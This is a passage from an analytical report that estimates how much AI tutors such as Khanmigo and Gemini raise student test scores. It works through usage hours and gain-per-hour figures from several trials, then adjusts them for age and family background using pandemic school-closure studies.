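Multiplying one of these weekly figures by 36 would overstate use over a school year. Thirty minutes a week for 36 weeks is 18 hours, but assigned students in Tennessee averaged 10.8 hours in the second year. The weekly figure comes from the weeks when the sessions were in full operation. The yearly total leaves out practice during testing periods, and some students joined partway through the year.

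The total of 10.8 hours also has to be adjusted for the imaginary district, because it includes Tennessee students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, and no one leaves a program that covers a whole grade. Khan similarly argues that the trial's assignment effects understate what the program can do. Dividing 10.8 by the 61 percent who were still taking part gives 17.7 hours. Daily sessions ran 25 to 40 minutes, and the middle of that range adds up to about 98 hours over 36 weeks, so participating students used about 18 percent of the scheduled time. The same share of the district's 54 scheduled hours is about 10 hours.

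Students will probably use the tutor less in a program's first year. In the winter and spring terms, participating students in Tennessee practised for 7.4 hours in the first year and 15.4 hours in the second. Since first-year use was about half as high, 5 hours is a better estimate than 10 for Question 2, which asks about a district's first full year. If teachers have children work alone with the tutor, as schools in the reading trials did, students would use 4 to 9 percent of the scheduled time, or about 2 to 5 hours. A reasonable estimate for an established program is therefore 10 hours, with a range from 2 to 17.

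The starting estimate is even lower when no sessions are scheduled. Oreopoulos and Low cite research finding that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year, and that figure excludes everyone who never uses the site.

The amount of conversation needs its own estimate. Tennessee students had about 1.7 chats for every 30 minutes of practice and sent roughly four messages in each, or about 14 messages an hour. About two of those 14 messages contained a mathematical question or some reasoning, so ten hours of practice would include around 20 such messages. For a tutor that steps in by itself, the number of walkthroughs students complete would be a better measure.

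Once a program has been running for a month or two, its own logs are better evidence than any of this. A forecaster should ask for the average minutes per week across all students with access, including those who have never logged on. An average taken only over the weeks when students log on can be five times as high, as it was in the reading trial held during school.

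## Estimating what an hour of use teaches

Ten hours with an AI tutor could raise a student's score noticeably or hardly at all, depending on g, the gain per hour. To estimate g, researchers need to know how long students used the tutor and how they later scored on a test taken without it, but few trials record both.

### The state of the trial evidence

Stanford's November 2026 review of AI in education, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found 28 new papers with causal evidence on tools for students, but most of that research took place in universities. Only five of the new student studies come from American schools, and the March edition had none. The review covers research through June 2026, so it doesn't include the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, which appeared in August.

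Results are mixed even for tools meant to help students learn rather than do their work for them. Some raised scores, and others did no better than static materials or ordinary practice software. Meltzer (2026) summarizes the review more harshly in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*: "Most AI tools don't help students learn."

That goes further than the evidence allows, because many of the studies were too small to detect a realistic benefit. In one experiment that found no gain, 50 German student teachers analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. If 25 people used each, the standard error of the difference between the groups is roughly

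√(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.28 SD.

An effect would have to reach about 0.55 SD to be distinguishable from chance. Adjusting for earlier scores would improve precision, but probably not enough to detect the effects of 0.05 to 0.20 SD that mathematics practice software usually has.

A forecaster will learn more from a handful of larger trials than from an average of many small studies. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 had positive findings, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, examined another meta-analysis, of experiments with ChatGPT. Of its 44 studies of learning, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had about 36 students.

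### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone, run with Fab AI, which led the evaluation. The trial tested Guided Learning, a setting that makes Google's chatbot Gemini lead students towards an answer with questions. It enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classrooms. Within each school and grade, about half the classrooms were randomly assigned to use Guided Learning, and the others kept their standard lessons.

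Teachers were asked to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. They began each lesson by introducing the topic and checking what students already knew. Students then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from prompts the teacher had written. One student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles in the next lesson. Afterwards the class discussed what it had found, and the teacher summed up.

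The assignment effect was 0.258 SD, with a 95 percent interval of 0.027 to 0.488. Classrooms averaged about 15 hours of use, more than Google had requested, and 69 percent of students reached 12 hours. Each hour raised scores by an estimated 0.016 SD (0.002 to 0.031). The comparison classes had ordinary mathematics lessons in the meantime, so this is the gain beyond what those lessons taught.

Google also reports that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.38 SD. This seems to conflict with the estimate of 0.016 SD per hour, which gives only 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The larger figure comes, in effect, from dividing 0.258 SD by the 69 percent of students who completed 12 hours. That method assumes that a student who did 11 hours gained nothing, and it credits anything students learned after the twelfth hour to the first twelve. The hourly estimate spreads the gain over all the hours. Dividing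 0.38 by 12 gives 0.032 SD per hour, twice the estimate from the trial.

Several features of the design make the result more credible. Google registered its analysis plan in advance, and a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and many taught both kinds of class, so differences in teaching skill are unlikely to explain the result. Staff stationed at the schools recorded only two cases of a comparison student sitting in on a Gemini lesson.

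The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With so few classrooms, an estimate had to reach about 0.23 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, the trial could have produced a significant positive result only by overestimating it. Google says this is the first of a series of trials in several countries, and the later ones will test whether the effect replicates.

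The trial also tested Gemini as part of a whole way of teaching. Students had a structured lesson, a partner, a class discussion and questions prepared by their teacher. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Google calls the program "not a technological fix" and considers the teachers' work as essential to the gains as Gemini. No comparison class did the same structured pair work with a textbook instead of the chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.258 SD gain came from the AI.

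Conversation records suggest that the lesson shaped how students used Gemini. About 97 percent of messages were on topic, and students were mainly trying to get an answer in only 5 percent of conversations. Google used another Gemini model to classify the messages and conversations, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Yet the students didn't type much. They and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, so if the two sides took turns, each pair sent about nine messages per hour of lessons. Tennessee students sent Khanmigo about 14 per hour of practice. The teacher's introduction and the class discussion took up part of each lesson in Sierra Leone, which explains some of the difference. Still, the larger gain in Sierra Leone doesn't seem to have come from more messages.

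### Trials in Ghana, Nigeria, Britain and Taiwan

The trial of Rori in Ghana covered eleven schools and found a gain of about 0.36 SD. If each of the two weekly sessions lasted half an hour and the program ran for 36 weeks, the gain would be about 0.01 SD per hour. This estimate is rough because it uses assumed hours rather than recorded use.

The World Bank tested an after-school program in Nigeria in which students practised English with an AI chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, lists it as a randomized trial with 759 secondary school students, a comparison group without AI and a final test taken without help. If the comparison students weren't studying English during those hours, a gain would show that the extra sessions helped, but a teacher with a textbook might have produced some of that gain.

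The pandemic tutoring programs did not settle whether a tutor has to be human. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, tested this more directly with 165 students in five British secondary schools. When a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat. A random draw decided whether a human tutor wrote the messages or an AI drafted them for an expert tutor to check before sending. Oreopoulos and Low report that students in the AI-drafted sessions did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone.

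This suggests that an AI can write tutoring messages about as well as a person can, at least in short chats about a known mistake. But the platform presented the tutor as human in both cases, and students might put less effort into answering a tutor they know is a machine. An expert could also stop a bad message. The comparison was with human tutoring rather than no tutoring, so it provides no estimate of g.

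In a trial in Taiwan, Chung and colleagues compared two ways of choosing practice problems for high school students learning the programming language Python. All the students used the same tutor, built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Half were randomly assigned a fixed sequence from easy to hard, and the other half got problems selected for them by an algorithm. The trial found a gain of 0.15 SD, which measures the effect of how the problems were chosen, not the effect of having the tutor.

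The algorithm estimates how well each student performs at the start, how well they could eventually perform, and how fast they learn. After each problem, a language model judges how many serious attempts the student made and whether they used the chat to understand the problem or to get the answer. The algorithm then updates its estimates and simulates many possible sequences of further problems at four levels of difficulty. It gives the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result, then repeats the process.

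The course lasted five months and ended with a written exam without digital devices. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent more time on them and made more attempts. Statistically, the extra time accounts for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they didn't assign time at random, so some other difference between students could explain the link. If their explanation is right, the algorithm worked mainly by increasing h, the hours of use, rather than g.

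These students may have been unusually willing to work. The Hechinger Report notes that all of them had volunteered, and those who passed earned a certificate they could use in college applications. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the program that wasn't comparable. Dropout was similar in the two groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

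### Comparing gains per hour

Only the Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials provide a gain per hour based on random assignment. In Tennessee, assignment to the program raised scores by 0.062 SD per school year over both years. Assigned students practised for an average of about 8.6 hours, so the gain was 0.062/8.6, or 0.0072 SD per hour. This assumes that the program affected scores only through the hours students spent on it.

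The estimate has a standard error of 0.0040, so the 95 percent range is about −0.001 to 0.015. Oreopoulos and Low left practice during testing periods out of the estimate, because practice can't improve a student's score on a test already taken. Including those hours would lower the estimate by roughly a quarter, to about 0.0054 SD.

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of Khan Academy practice without AI, using three years of records on more than 200,000 American students. Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year gained 0.031 SD more than classes that didn't practise, or 0.0047 SD per hour. Classes that were especially good at turning practice into mastered skills gained 0.0086 SD per hour.

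The study wasn't a randomized trial, but it avoids the most obvious errors. Yamkovenko, who worked on the study and leads research on effectiveness at Khan Academy, explains the method in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. The researchers measured each student's exposure by how much the student's classmates practised, so an individual's motivation couldn't easily distort the result. They also compared each teacher's results in years when the class practised more with results in years when it practised less, which removes lasting differences between teachers.

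A teacher might still have improved in other ways in the same year. If teaching had improved in general, reading scores should have risen too, but the researchers found no link between mathematics practice and reading scores. That check wouldn't detect a school that introduced Khan Academy as part of a wider push on mathematics, so 0.0047 SD may be slightly too high.

| Program | Gain per hour | What counts as an hour | Comparison |
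|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy without AI, U.S. classes | 0.0047 SD | Recorded practice, averaged over the class | Classes that did not practise on Khan Academy |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, Tennessee | 0.0072 SD | Recorded practice by the student | Remedial sessions, often with other software |
| Gemini lessons, Sierra Leone | 0.016 SD | Lesson time, from attendance records | Standard mathematics lessons |

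The Tennessee gain is 0.0025 SD per hour higher than the gain without AI, but that difference is smaller than its standard error, so the AI tutor might have helped, made no difference or done slight harm. One argument for a positive effect is that the Tennessee students were all behind in mathematics, and Eames and colleagues found smaller gains per hour for weaker students. But they also practised in supervised sessions, with exercises matched to their test scores, which might have made their practice more efficient with or without Khanmigo.

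The gain per hour in Sierra Leone is more than twice the gain in Tennessee, but the difference of 0.0088 SD per hour has a standard error of about 0.0084, so it could also be chance. If the difference is real, it has several possible explanations besides a better AI.

Usual practice differed between Tennessee and Sierra Leone. Most of the Tennessee schools used other practice software in at least some of their comparison sessions. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, especially in rural areas, so the lessons that Gemini replaced may have taught less.

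An experiment in India makes this explanation more plausible. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* describes the experiment, which took place in residential government middle schools in Uttar Pradesh. According to Khan Academy, all the schools had its practice software, but only some had a supervisor who made sure that students used it for about an hour a week. Students in the supervised schools scored 0.44 to 0.47 SD higher at the end of the year than those in the comparison schools. Even if the comparison schools had never used the software, an hour a week for 36 weeks would imply a gain of at least 0.012 SD per hour. Well-supervised practice software may therefore teach nearly as much per hour in a poorer country as the Gemini lessons did.

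The tests also differed. In Sierra Leone, half the questions covered material from the weeks of the trial, and the other half covered broader skills. Students in Tennessee took a general screening test, which can include more questions on topics they never practised. Effects are usually larger on tests that closely match what was taught.

Novelty could have helped too. Teachers in Sierra Leone said students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons and asked for more time. The trial ended after nine weeks, so nobody knows whether they would still do so after a year. In Tennessee, by contrast, students used the program over two school years, and the larger gains came in the second.

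The definition of an hour has the opposite effect. In Sierra Leone, an hour includes the teacher's introduction and the class discussion, while in Tennessee it includes only recorded practice. Participating students in Tennessee used about 18 percent of their scheduled time, so they gained only about 0.0013 SD per scheduled hour. Some scheduled sessions never took place, but this figure still matters to a school planning its timetable. The Gemini lessons may have been more effective partly because teachers used the whole period.

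### Design features that recur in successful programs

In Ghana, Sierra Leone, Tennessee and India, students used the program at school, during time set aside for it. They rarely had to choose what to work on. Teachers in Sierra Leone wrote the opening prompts, and Khan Academy chose exercises based on students' test scores. The British platform started a chat when it detected a misconception. An adult usually took responsibility for the session. The tutors in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Taiwan withheld answers, at least until students had made an effort.

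The fact that these features recur doesn't prove they cause the gains. Researchers who design careful trials tend to include all of them, and programs that failed may have had some of them too. Khanmigo, for instance, withheld answers, and most students didn't talk to it as a result.

Researchers have tested a few features separately. The Taiwanese trial supports choosing problems to suit each student, and the Indian one supports supervision. Walker and colleagues note that the AI tutor in the NUMI experiment produced a significant gain on the practised material only when students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly. On a short test a week later, the estimated effects were positive but small and imprecise.

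The case for building special teaching methods into a chatbot is weaker. An experiment with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 compared ordinary ChatGPT with versions that encouraged them to use learning strategies or to think about why the subject was useful. Students learned no more with either version than with ordinary ChatGPT. Withholding answers has had mixed results. In one experiment, American college students learned more when they got the answer and an explanation immediately than when a chatbot first gave them encouragement and hints.

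None of the trials that lasted a term or longer compared the same product with and without its AI tutor. In a setting like Sierra Leone's, researchers could do this by assigning classes at random to four groups:

- standard lessons
- structured pair lessons with a textbook
- standard lessons with Gemini
- structured pair lessons with Gemini

If structured lessons with a textbook worked as well as those with Gemini, schools could get the same benefit without buying the AI. If Gemini helped only in structured lessons, giving students access without training their teachers would achieve little. These possibilities matter for forecasts because a district can turn on a chatbot in a day but needs much longer to change how its teachers run a lesson.

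### Why the gain per hour can't be multiplied indefinitely

The trial compared classes that had about 15 hours of Gemini lessons with classes that had none, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the hundredth hour. No one should expect 100 hours to raise scores by 1.6 SD, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to almost the 95th, even though multiplying 0.016 SD per hour by 100 gives that figure.

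Suppose that the tutor first clears up the misunderstandings that are easiest to fix, so that each hour teaches a little less than the one before. One curve with this shape is

gain = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−h/23)),

where h is the number of hours and 0.5 SD is the most a student can gain. I chose the numbers so that the curve predicts 0.24 SD at 15 hours, the same as a steady 0.016 SD per hour.

At 10 hours of use, the two estimates are still close: 0.18 SD from the curve and 0.16 SD from the steady rate. At 100 hours, the curve gives 0.49 SD and the steady rate gives 1.6 SD. A trial with 15 hours of use can't show which is more accurate.

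The evidence on diminishing returns is thin. Eames and colleagues found that gains rose roughly in a straight line with practice, but the classes behind their main estimate averaged only 11 minutes a week, and their projections stop at 30 minutes a week. In the second year of the Tennessee program, newly assigned students gained 0.219 SD, compared with 0.093 SD for students who were also in it the first year. This might reflect diminishing returns, but the groups were small, and students who had improved most in the first year were less likely to still be in remedial mathematics.

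More hours of tutoring also take more time from something else. Sierra Leone's students have about three hours of mathematics a week, so 100 hours of Gemini would take up every lesson for 33 weeks. A school would then replace its best lessons as well as its weakest, which would raise r, the amount students would have learned in the time the tutor takes.

A reasonable estimate of the gain over usual practice is 0.006 SD per hour in a high-income country where schools schedule time for the tutor. This lies between the results for Khan Academy with and without Khanmigo. A range from zero to 0.012 SD per hour allows for chance, stronger alternatives in the comparison group and better tutors than those tested so far. These figures apply to roughly the first 20 hours in a year. They come from tests students took without the tutor, so w in the formula for lasting effect is 1.

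If teachers will build whole lessons around the tutor, a higher estimate is justified, though not the full 0.016 SD. Suppose a forecaster would have guessed 0.006 SD per hour for such lessons before seeing the Sierra Leone trial, with an uncertainty of 0.005 SD. The trial's own standard error is about 0.0074 SD, so its result should get a weight of

0.005² / (0.005² + 0.0074²) = 0.31.

Moving 31 percent of the way from 0.006 to 0.016 SD per hour gives about 0.009, before adjusting for the difference between Sierra Leone and a richer country.

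## Adjusting for students' age

The estimate of 10 hours of use a year comes from American middle schools, as does much of the evidence for a gain of 0.006 SD per hour. A forecaster applying these numbers to seven-year-olds or undergraduates has to decide whether age changes them. Most people expect older students to cope better with screens, because they can organise their own work and need less help to stay on task. If so, the estimates should be higher for older students and lower for young children.

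### Younger and older pupils during the closures

On average, the pandemic studies don't show this pattern. Betthäuser and colleagues found a median learning deficit of 0.12 SD in both primary and secondary schools. They estimated the difference between the two at 0.01 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 SD in one direction to 0.03 SD in the other, so the true difference could be half as large as the deficit. They also note that some countries, such as Denmark, kept older pupils at home longer, partly because they expected them to manage better. If longer closures did more harm, as the comparison of American districts suggests, older pupils may have learned more per week at home and still ended up just as far behind.

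Switzerland closed all its schools on 16 March 2020 and reopened them on 11 May, so younger and older pupils spent the same eight weeks at home. Tomasik, Helbling and Moser (2021), in *Educational gains of in-person vs. distance learning in primary and secondary schools*, studied 28,685 pupils whose teachers set them tests in mathematics and German on software that many Swiss schools already used. They estimated how fast pupils improved during the closures and during the eight weeks before:

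| Pupils | Rate of progress in school | Rate of progress at home | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 3 to 6 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Grades 7 to 9 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

In the study, primary pupils' progress fell by more than half, while the fall for secondary pupils was too small to distinguish from chance. Progress also became much more uneven among primary pupils, with some seeming to do better at home and others falling back sharply. The spread among secondary pupils did not change noticeably.

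Tomasik and colleagues conclude that older pupils could compensate for the closures, a stronger claim than the numbers support. Older pupils were improving slowly even in school, so they had less progress to lose, and their pace still fell by a third. The falls for younger and older pupils differ by 0.020, with a standard error of about 0.010 if the four estimates are independent, so the difference is of borderline statistical significance. Only about 15 percent of the pupils with mathematics results took tests in both periods, so the comparison is largely between different children. Pupils also presumably took the later tests at home, where a parent could help.

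An early review, *Effects of COVID-19-Related School Closures on Student Achievement*, also says younger children suffered more, but it cites the Swiss study for this, so it isn't independent evidence. *Just the right amount of caution?* (Hall, Lindskog and Lundin, 2025) provides some independent evidence from Sweden. It compared lower secondary schools that taught remotely with schools that kept teaching in person, and found that pupils scored about the same on grade 9 standardized tests.

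Secondary students in the Brazilian state of São Paulo did much worse. Lichand, Doria and colleagues (2022), in *The impacts of remote learning in secondary education during the pandemic*, estimate that remote learning lowered their test scores by 0.32 SD and more than quadrupled their risk of dropping out. So being older may have helped pupils in two rich countries, but it did not protect students everywhere.

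### Children who were too young for remote lessons

Children who were very young in 2020 may also show an age effect. Chalkbeat's *Pandemic left younger students struggling to make academic progress* (2024) reports test results from Curriculum Associates for about 4 million American pupils. Children who started first grade in autumn 2021, after a kindergarten year during the pandemic, were consistently behind earlier first graders. Children who started kindergarten that autumn read about as well as kindergartners had before the pandemic, but fell behind over the next few years, when schools were open.

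Even younger children are also behind. NWEA found that first and second graders in spring 2025 scored below pre-pandemic levels, although they were of daycare age in 2020 and 2021. Their math had been improving, but their reading had not. K-12 Dive reports that 66 percent of American students in kindergarten to grade 2 were on track in reading at the end of the 2025–26 school year, no better than the year before.

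These children never had remote lessons, so they can't have lost anything from them. The pandemic may have harmed them in other ways, for example by disrupting daycare or putting strain on their parents. But Huff, a researcher at Curriculum Associates, argues in the Miami Herald that the disruption of 2020 and 2021 can no longer be the "sole or primary cause" of the low scores. Weak results in the early grades are therefore not evidence that young children learn badly from screens.

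### Two physics lessons at Harvard

If independence is what matters, AI tutors should work best for adults. The most encouraging result comes from Harvard, where the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested an AI tutor on 194 students in an introductory course in autumn 2023. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), one group learned a topic in class while the other learned it at home with the tutor, and the groups swapped for a second topic the next week. The swap means the result can't simply reflect one group being stronger.

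Students took a short test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and Kestin and Miller report that students gained about twice as much with AI as in the class. If they gained exactly twice as much, the average before the lesson was 2.8. The class was a demanding comparison because its students worked on problems together and got feedback from an instructor instead of listening to a lecture.

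The tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* explains that Kestin gave it the correct solutions and the feedback he planned to use in class. The tutor kept its messages short, revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try each problem first. Sessions took place at fixed times, with someone supervising over Zoom.

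The experiment shows that adults can learn a new topic quickly from a carefully prepared tutor, but the tests came immediately after the lessons, so it doesn't show how much they remembered at the end of the term. Kestin thinks that AI is better at introducing new material than at tutoring that depends on knowing a particular student. When he tried the tutor as a homework assistant, it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones.

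Students can also do well with fewer limits on their use of an AI tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, and others also had an AI tutor, which raised scores by 0.23 SD. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. Unrestricted access is evidently not harmful in itself when adults have a set task and a reason to learn the material.

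### A term of open access at Maryland

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose who would get an AI tutor for their classes. The classes had 2,379 students in subjects from biology to English. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered questions using course materials that the instructor had selected. Students with access could use it all term or ignore it, and they reached it through the online system where they found their readings and handed in work.

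Final grades were 0.29 SD lower in classes with the tutor, a difference just short of statistical significance. The evidence was clearer when Liu and colleagues compared only sections of the same course: grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the tutor. Students in those sections also used the online system on fewer days, and their recorded participation, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college.

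Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from other ways of learning. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. Students who used the tutor were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

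The trouble with this explanation is that hardly anyone used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of students with access ever tried it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the tutor affected only its users, their grades would have to fall by

0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 SD

to lower the average by 0.29 SD. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, and a few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do so much damage.

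The offer of a tutor might have affected the other 85 percent indirectly. Students in both groups could use ChatGPT and similar tools, and some may have taken the offer of an official AI tutor as a sign that using AI for coursework was acceptable. The result could also be due to chance. Instructors set and mark their own students' assignments, so one who marks strictly or sets few online quizzes lowers the figures for a whole class. With about 15 instructors in each group, such differences may not average out.

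The university's provost, who commissioned the trial and is one of its authors, is also cautious. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she says in Palmer (2026), *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. The university is still holding off on a wider release.

*Use of AI in the classroom doesn't lead to higher grades* (Athol Daily News, 2025) describes a smaller comparison at the University of Massachusetts. A professor allowed AI in one of two sections of a course, with guidance on how to use it, and banned it in the other. Exam results and final grades were similar. The section allowed to use AI was the one that usually did slightly worse, so AI could have helped slightly, and two classes are very little evidence. Still, the results show no sign of a loss as large as Maryland's.

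### Why the results differ

The Harvard trial guaranteed that students would use the tutor, so it mainly measures g, the gain per hour. In the Maryland trial, students chose whether to use the tutor, and h, the hours of use, was close to zero for most of them. Even if Maryland's tutor had taught as well as Harvard's, it could have raised average grades only a little, because 85 percent of students never opened it. Low use explains why Maryland saw no benefit, but not why grades fell.

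The tutors also taught differently. Maryland's tutor gave answers directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term.

Harvard's selective admissions may also matter, since Maryland's students had a wider range of backgrounds and were taking many different subjects. In the experiments at West Point and Geneva, students with stronger school records seemed to cope better with online teaching. But in the Maryland trial, students with better high school grades generally used the tutor less than those in the bottom quarter. A more selective university would therefore not necessarily have seen more use, and the fixed schedule seems to explain the difference in use better than the students' ability does.

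For a similar offer of open access at another university, a forecaster might start at zero, with an uncertainty of 0.05 SD. The Maryland result for all courses has a standard error of about 0.16 SD, judging by its reported significance, so it should get a weight of

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.16²) = 0.09.

Moving 9 percent of the way from zero to −0.29 SD gives about −0.03 SD. The result for identical courses would justify a slightly lower forecast, but not one close to −0.37 SD.

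### What to change in the forecast

Age matters mainly because it affects how well a student can use a particular tutor. A six-year-old who can't yet read the replies will learn almost nothing from a text-based tutor, and slow typing takes up much of the session. A tutor that speaks and listens could remove much of this difficulty. Goblins has shown some promise with speech, but its users were in middle school.

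Young children also need more supervision, but older students may not use a tutor without it either. In Robinson and colleagues' elementary reading trials, nearly half of the children working alone never used the tutor. At Maryland, 85 percent of the adults never used theirs. The programs differed too much to compare directly, but these figures don't justify raising h for older students unless someone schedules the sessions.

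Older students have more chances to let AI do their work, because they have more homework that a chatbot can complete and they do more of it out of a teacher's sight. A young child using a restricted program in class has fewer chances to avoid the work. For teenagers and undergraduates, a forecaster should therefore give little weight to better homework and look for results from tests taken without AI.

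Older students probably give up less learning when a lesson is replaced. In the Swiss study, primary pupils progressed more than three times as fast in school as secondary pupils. If young children elsewhere also learn faster from ordinary lessons, an AI tutor has to teach them more per hour than it teaches older students to match those lessons.

The existing estimates can stay the same for students aged about 11 to 14. They can also apply to high school students if the school schedules the sessions, because there isn't enough evidence to raise them. If students have open access but no scheduled sessions, the forecast should be close to zero.

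For children under about ten, a reasonable approach is to keep the central gain at 0.006 SD per hour but double the width of the range, so that it runs from −0.006 to 0.018 instead of from zero to 0.012. The pandemic studies found no age difference clear enough to justify changing the central estimate. Human tutoring has worked especially well for young children, so a good spoken AI tutor might do better than the current estimate. But an AI tutor that relies on text children can't read, or that replaces good teaching, could do harm.

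Expected use should be lower for this age group. Children in the reading trials used between 4 and 16 percent of the scheduled time, which would be about 2 to 9 of the 54 hours scheduled in the imaginary district. With 4 hours as the central estimate, the expected gain is about 0.024 SD, compared with 0.06 SD for a middle school student who uses the tutor for 10 hours.

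## Adjusting for family income, prior attainment and country

The word "disadvantaged" can describe a child from a poor family, a child with low test scores or a child in a poor country. Many children are all three, but a forecaster has to consider each separately. Family income affects how much help and quiet a child has at home, and often which school the child attends. Prior attainment affects what a student can do with a tutor's questions. A country's wealth affects how much the usual lesson teaches, and therefore how much a tutor can add. The best mathematics student in a Sierra Leonean class may well come from a poorer family than anyone in the Tennessee trial. The Tennessee students were all behind in mathematics, yet about a third did not qualify for free or reduced-price school meals.

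### Family background during the closures

The Netherlands closed its schools for only eight weeks in spring 2020, and no country had a higher rate of broadband access. Dutch primary pupils take national tests in January or February and again in June, so the closure fell between two tests. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared pupils' progress between the two tests in 2020 with progress in the three previous years, using data on about 350,000 children aged 8 to 11.

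The average pupil lost 3.16 percentile points, or 0.08 standard deviations. Dutch pupils normally gain that much in eight to ten weeks, so they learned little or nothing at home. Children whose parents had the least education lost about 4.3 points, compared with 3.1 points for children of better-educated parents. The difference was larger in comparisons of children from the same families in different years, where the least advantaged group lost 60 percent more than the others.

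These percentages make the difference sound larger than it is. The gap between 4.3 and 3.1 points is about 0.03 SD, and only 8 percent of pupils had parents in the two lowest categories of education. The study is especially useful here because Engzell and colleagues found little evidence that losses in the Dutch data depended on pupils' earlier scores, even though they varied with parents' education.

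A second Dutch study, *Sharp increase in inequality in education in times of the COVID-19-pandemic* (Haelermans, Korthals and colleagues, 2022), used records on almost 300,000 primary pupils and also found that learning became more unequal by family background. To see whether this was common elsewhere, Betthäuser and colleagues collected 211 estimates of how the gap between children from richer and poorer backgrounds had changed. Some studies measured background by parents' income, others by parents' education, free school meals or neighbourhood, so averaging the results made no sense. Betthäuser and colleagues instead counted how many estimates showed a narrower gap, no change or a wider gap.

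A large majority of the 211 estimates showed a wider gap, in mathematics and reading, in primary and secondary schools, and at every stage of the pandemic. This is good evidence that the gap widened, but it doesn't show by how much, because a gap that grew by 0.01 SD counts the same as one that grew by 0.20 SD. One study can also contribute many estimates, so 211 estimates are much weaker evidence than 211 separate studies would be.

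### Remote teaching in richer and poorer American schools

Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic*, measured the change in the United States and traced much of it to remote teaching. They followed 2.1 million students in grades 3 to 8 from autumn 2019 to autumn 2021 and compared their progress with that of similar students from 2017 to 2019. They classed schools as low-poverty if fewer than a quarter of students received free or reduced-price lunches, and as high-poverty if more than three quarters did.

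The table shows how much more learning students lost in mathematics at schools that taught remotely, or partly remotely, for all of 2020–21 than at schools with similar poverty levels that taught in person.

| Teaching in 2020–21 | Low-poverty schools | High-poverty schools |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid all year | 0.03 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Remote all year | 0.20 SD | 0.36 SD |

Where schools stayed open all year, students in high- and low-poverty schools lost about the same amount in mathematics. The extra harm from remote teaching in high-poverty schools was similar when Goldhaber and colleagues compared schools within the same district, so poor organisation by poorer districts can't be the whole explanation. The published version, *The Educational Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction* (2023), reports that reading gaps widened even in areas that stayed in person, perhaps because children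 learn more of their reading at home.

High-poverty schools also taught remotely for about five and a half weeks longer than low-poverty schools. Overall, their students fell 0.168 SD further short of expectations in mathematics. The longer periods of remote and hybrid teaching account for 30 percent of this difference, and the greater harm such teaching did in poorer schools accounts for 51 percent. Closing every school for the same number of weeks would therefore still have widened the gap.

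In the same data, most of the apparent disadvantage of low scorers came from the schools they attended. Among students of the same race, those who started in the bottom quarter lost 0.078 SD more than those who started in the top quarter. Among students at the same school, the difference was only 0.022 SD. Without the comparison within schools, someone could easily mistake a difference between schools for a difference by prior attainment.

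These results group students by school poverty rather than family income, so a poor child in a wealthy school counts as a low-poverty student. Goldhaber and colleagues also acknowledge that stress on families may have both lowered scores and persuaded officials to keep buildings closed. Even so, open schools seem to protect poorer students in mathematics. Students keep that protection when they use an AI tutor in class but lose it when they use one at home.

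### Who used Zearn

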